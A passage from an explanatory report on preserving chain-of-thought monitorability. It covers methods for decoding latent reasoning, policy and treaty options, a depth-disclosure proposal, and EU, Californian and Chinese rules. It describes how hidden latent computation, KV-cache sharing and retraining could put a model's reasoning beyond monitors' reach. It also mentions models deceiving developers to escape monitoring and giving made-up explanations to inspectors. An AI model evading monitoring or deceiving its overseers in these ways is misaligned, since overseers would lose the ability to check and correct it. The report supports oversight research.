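They then searched automatically for a complete correct solution, working back from the answer and requiring each calculation's inputs to appear before its result. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they found one for 65% of the problems that the model got right. The figure rose to 93% when they also accepted numbers from the question as inputs. For the other three models, it was 8% to 17%, and 65% to 71% when they accepted numbers from the question. As a control, they searched for solutions to five unrelated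 problems, and found at least one in at most 8% of cases.

That search needs the correct solution in advance, which a monitor wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore built a second method:

1. Take the likeliest whole number at each latent step and list the calculations that could have produced it.
2. Change one of the numbers that a candidate calculation uses, run the model again, and see whether the decoded result changes as it should. Do this three times for each calculation.
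3. Link the calculations that pass into a chain that ends at the answer.

For correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method recovered a full chain 93% of the time when only one of the three checks had to succeed, and 67% when all three did. It scored up to 62 percentage points lower on wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower when Coconut ran on the larger Llama model, though CODI's scores hardly changed with model size.

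These results are impressive for monitoring school arithmetic. Safety monitoring is harder because it requires following reasoning that has gone wrong, where this method works worst. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that the models may be readable only because they learned from written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might not store its steps as recognisable numbers. They also don't claim to have shown that the model uses the chains they found.

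*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a reason for that caution. It compared Coconut and CODI with control models that lacked either the feedback of hidden states or the staged training. The controls also contained decodable arithmetic, and the patterns did not always affect the models' behavior. So a monitor could decode a sensible calculation from a hidden state even if that calculation had little effect on the answer.

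Another approach is to build the decoder along with the model. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model whose latent steps decode into written reasoning. The decoded text contained every expected intermediate result, in the right order, on about half of the questions, which was more than the comparison models achieved. When the researchers edited a question to change an intermediate value, the decoded text usually changed to match. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map could reconstruct written steps from latent vectors with high fidelity in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

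Sheffield and colleagues doubt that reading internal states will fully replace a written CoT, and they predict that this kind of reading will work less well as models grow. The fall in Coconut's scores between GPT-2 and Llama fits that prediction, though it is one comparison between two small models. On present evidence, decoding gives a lab little excuse to give up readable text, so Biddulph's worry applies more to a future decoder that works well than to existing ones. The argument for keeping results private is stronger for scaling recipes than for decoding methods, because scaling recipes help anyone who wants to build a large opaque model.

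### Agreements, laws and treaties

If persuasion isn't enough, companies or governments could coordinate. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, sets out three ways to do this. Delaney described them further in the post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*.

| Option | What it requires | Whom it could reach |
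|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Companies all promise to keep the CoT monitorable | Companies that sign |
| Domestic policy | A law requires it of sufficiently advanced models, or the government buys only models that meet a standard | Developers under that government's authority, or those that want its business |
| International agreement | Governments, above all those of the United States and China, adopt compatible rules | Developers in the participating countries |

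The right choice depends on the monitorability tax. If it is low, companies may manage by themselves. If it is high, promises may be broken, and if a country passes a law, its AI industry may fall behind or move abroad.

Company agreements, laws and procurement rules don't fit university groups or small open-weight developers very well. These groups have little reason to sign an agreement among large companies, and a law limited to "sufficiently advanced" models would leave out Huginn and Ouro. Procurement rules would work only indirectly. A government department that runs a downloaded model may never sign a contract with its developer, but the department could still refuse to use opaque models, and cloud companies could refuse to host them.

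How easily a rule can be enforced depends on what it covers. Biddulph imagined a law requiring AI models to be able to explain their decisions. A developer could train a latent-reasoning model to produce plausible explanations, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether they were true or made up afterwards. A rule about architecture avoids this problem because an inspector can check the model's design. Biddulph also thought such laws would be easier to pass before labs had invested in latent reasoning and had a reason to lobby against them.

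*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts from the risk that a country may see a strategic benefit in cheating on an agreement. Each government therefore needs some way to detect violations by the others, in addition to inspectors at home. Many of the same mechanisms would work for domestic rules. Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures for all three of their options and want governments to start building the infrastructure now, however large or small the tax turns out to be.

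Delaney and his colleagues informally polled technical AI safety researchers on how much efficiency developers might eventually give up by keeping AI reasoning legible. The median guess was that neuralese would be 10 times as efficient by the time artificial general intelligence arrives, though the answers varied enormously. Delaney suspected that coordination would fail if neuralese were more than about three times as efficient. The poll concerned full neuralese in the future, so it is weak evidence about looping, for which *SMELT* estimated a saving of at most 18%. If both numbers are roughly right, an agreement not to loop would sacrifice little efficiency today, while an agreement against a later, better method might not hold.

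When the report came out, Delaney also doubted whether preserving the CoT for a while would be a good idea. If companies kept to written reasoning for several years and the agreement then collapsed, they would rush to apply all the computing power they had built up to the newly permitted architectures. That could cause a sudden and dangerous jump in capabilities. But those years would also give researchers more insight into how models think, and better-understood models could help with safety research. He called himself "pretty undecided" but guessed that the CoT was still worth trying to preserve.

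The danger of a sudden jump depends on how much developers would gain by switching. The agreement's collapse would matter a great deal if the new architecture were 10 times as efficient, but developers would have little reason to rush if it saved 18%. Coordination is therefore most likely to backfire when the gain is large, which is also when it is most likely to fail.

Some steps make sense however large the tax is. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability evaluations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk given while he was at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) similarly said that most policy interventions involve complicated trade-offs, but that measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions seemed to have no significant downside. Delaney and colleagues also want outside researchers to develop ways to monitor and control the next generation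 of architectures, in case the present one can't be preserved. Biddulph decided against similar research for fear of encouraging labs.

### Making architecture public

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, published its disclosure proposal on 10 September 2026, nine days after the leak about Astra. The proposal would let companies choose their architectures but make the choice visible.

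Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Redwood wants prototypes included because a company can drop an unmonitorable design more easily early in development.

An independent evaluator would verify the figures. The evaluator might not need to see the design, since it could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. This is a compromise with trade secrecy, and the check depends on employees' willingness to talk. OpenAI's recent dismissals of three safety researchers may discourage them from doing so.

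Each company would also publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning. The policy would define which designs count, explain what evidence would show that such a design had not made monitoring worse, and describe how the company trades performance against monitorability. Redwood also asks companies to reveal roughly how much of their research computing and how many of their researchers they devote to such designs. That would go well beyond the existing voluntary norm.

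Open-weight models provide the yardstick. Redwood suggests that companies publish their method of calculating depth, apply it to open-weight models as well, and report each secret model's depth as a multiple of a public one's. The reason is that the raw numbers depend heavily on the method. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17),

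where the brackets mean rounding up. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers that are 5,376 numbers wide, and handles about 131,000 tokens. The formula gives 62 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,332, less than half of the 11,662 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for the same model by counting simpler operations. A company that published only "12,000" would tell outsiders very little. "2.3 times the largest Gemma 3, by this method" would tell them a lot.

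By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, no open-weight model with a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. Looping can close the gap quickly, since they estimate that doubling a model's depth this way is equivalent to years of ordinary growth.

The proposal addresses companies near the frontier, but it could also cover some open-weight developers. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on most of the measures, so several would be close to the six-month limit. A small looped model like Nanbeige's would be too far behind the frontier to be covered.

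### What outsiders can check, and what users can change

Redwood's verification procedure exists because closed labs keep their designs secret. After the Astra leak, the public had one sentence from Pachocki about a factor of two. Anyone can read an open-weight model's published settings for the number of layers, their width and the loop count, then follow the code to see which results go where. Sheffield and colleagues say consumer AI models can already work out a reasonable bound on depth from such details.

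Sheffield and colleagues have already run such checks and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have much higher depth per layer than more standard transformers. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their measure, which counts long chains of operations that take very little compute. Kimi K3 uses a component called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the text in an internal state. The researchers consider this somewhat concerning for monitorability, although the increase in depth is moderate because the same calculation can also run mostly in parallel. So at least one leading open-weight developer has already made its model's hidden computation deeper, without looping it.

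A check of the published version doesn't cover changes people make after downloading it. They can change the number of loops in a looped model, for example, although Ouro got worse when its developers tried eight loops instead of four. Less obvious settings matter too. Sheffield and colleagues cite a September 2026 post on one of them, titled *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*.

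The problem is easiest to see in Ouro. Normally, when the model starts its first loop on a new token, it can read only what its first loop computed for earlier tokens. In the memory-saving mode that Zhu and colleagues tested, the first loop instead reads what the fourth loop computed for them, so a hidden calculation can continue from where the previous token's loops ended. In the larger, 48-layer Ouro, each new token could add 3 × 48 = 144 layers to that calculation. After 100 tokens that is 14,400 layers, compared with 192 in the normal mode, even though the weights are the same. Nobody has shown that Ouro uses this path, and it is unlikely to have learned to, because its training never included it.

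A user with some computing power can also retrain the model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, at the University of Maryland, turned Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama, an ordinary model that reasons in text, into a latent reasoner. With CODI's method, it solved slightly fewer of the maths problems than a version trained to write out its steps (56.0% compared with 59.4%) and used fewer than half as many tokens. It is unknown whether the conversion works on a model hundreds of times larger, but a rule that binds only the original developer couldn't prevent anyone from trying.

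### Whom existing laws reach

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture. This exemption gives developers a reason to publish information that lets outsiders check a model for loops.

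The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

The usual estimate of training computation is six operations for every parameter and every token. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 3 billion parameters twice and trained on 28 trillion tokens, which gives

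6 × 2 × 3 billion × 28 trillion ≈ 10²⁴,

or a tenth of the threshold. Even DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model of late 2024, comes to only about 3.3 × 10²⁴, because each token used 37 billion of its parameters. Academic work is mostly outside the Act, which excludes models developed solely for scientific research and research on models before release. And under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Retraining a model to use latent steps could cost far less.

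The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to addressing legible reasoning. Developers of systemic-risk models who sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report should include information that bears on how well safeguards work, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that this turns the 2025 appeal for monitorability reporting into a filing to the AI Office. However, the code doesn't forbid the loss of legibility, and reporting it to a regulator isn't the same as telling the public.

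OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can argue for another way to do so.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, 10 times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers the risk of a model getting around its developer's oversight during internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

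A company could reasonably discuss monitorability under those headings, but SB 53 doesn't mention readable reasoning or restrict any architecture. It has no exemption for open weights, but its compute and revenue thresholds already exclude universities and small developers. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single reporting standard for internal-use risks under SB 53, RAISE and the EU code. Regulators could add opaque serial depth to these reports without a new law. This would help at the frontier labs, where internal use is the main concern, but would do little about weights that are already public.

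### China and the talks with Washington

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service. Its 2023 interim measures apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China, but not to research that never reaches the public. They mostly cover content, training data and users' rights.

The nearest Chinese counterpart to the legible-reasoning norm is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025. The 2024 text called on developers to keep improving explainability and to clearly explain a system's internal structure and reasoning logic. This guidance carries no penalties and doesn't specifically call for written reasoning. A developer could try to meet it with explanations produced after the fact, which is the loophole Biddulph feared in a Western law.

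An agreement between the U.S. and Chinese governments could in principle reach developers that the voluntary norm does not. At the end of September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments agreed to keep talking, with the next exchange due by November, but announced no rules on how developers build models.

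Even before the summit, Galetti, a philosophy researcher at the University of Johannesburg, doubted that the US government would protect readable reasoning. In an opinion piece for Business Day, he argued that American officials who want to stay ahead of China would be tempted by any design that improves performance without requiring more data centres. He also noted reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government trusted the other to keep its word, but he thought both had an interest in preventing uncontrollable models.

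The difference between open and closed models would complicate any deal on architecture. American officials could inspect the released models of DeepSeek or Moonshot without asking anyone. To learn how many times GPT-6 Astra runs its layers, Chinese officials would have to trust OpenAI's account or negotiate an inspection that both OpenAI and Washington would accept. Neither side could check unreleased models from the other's companies.
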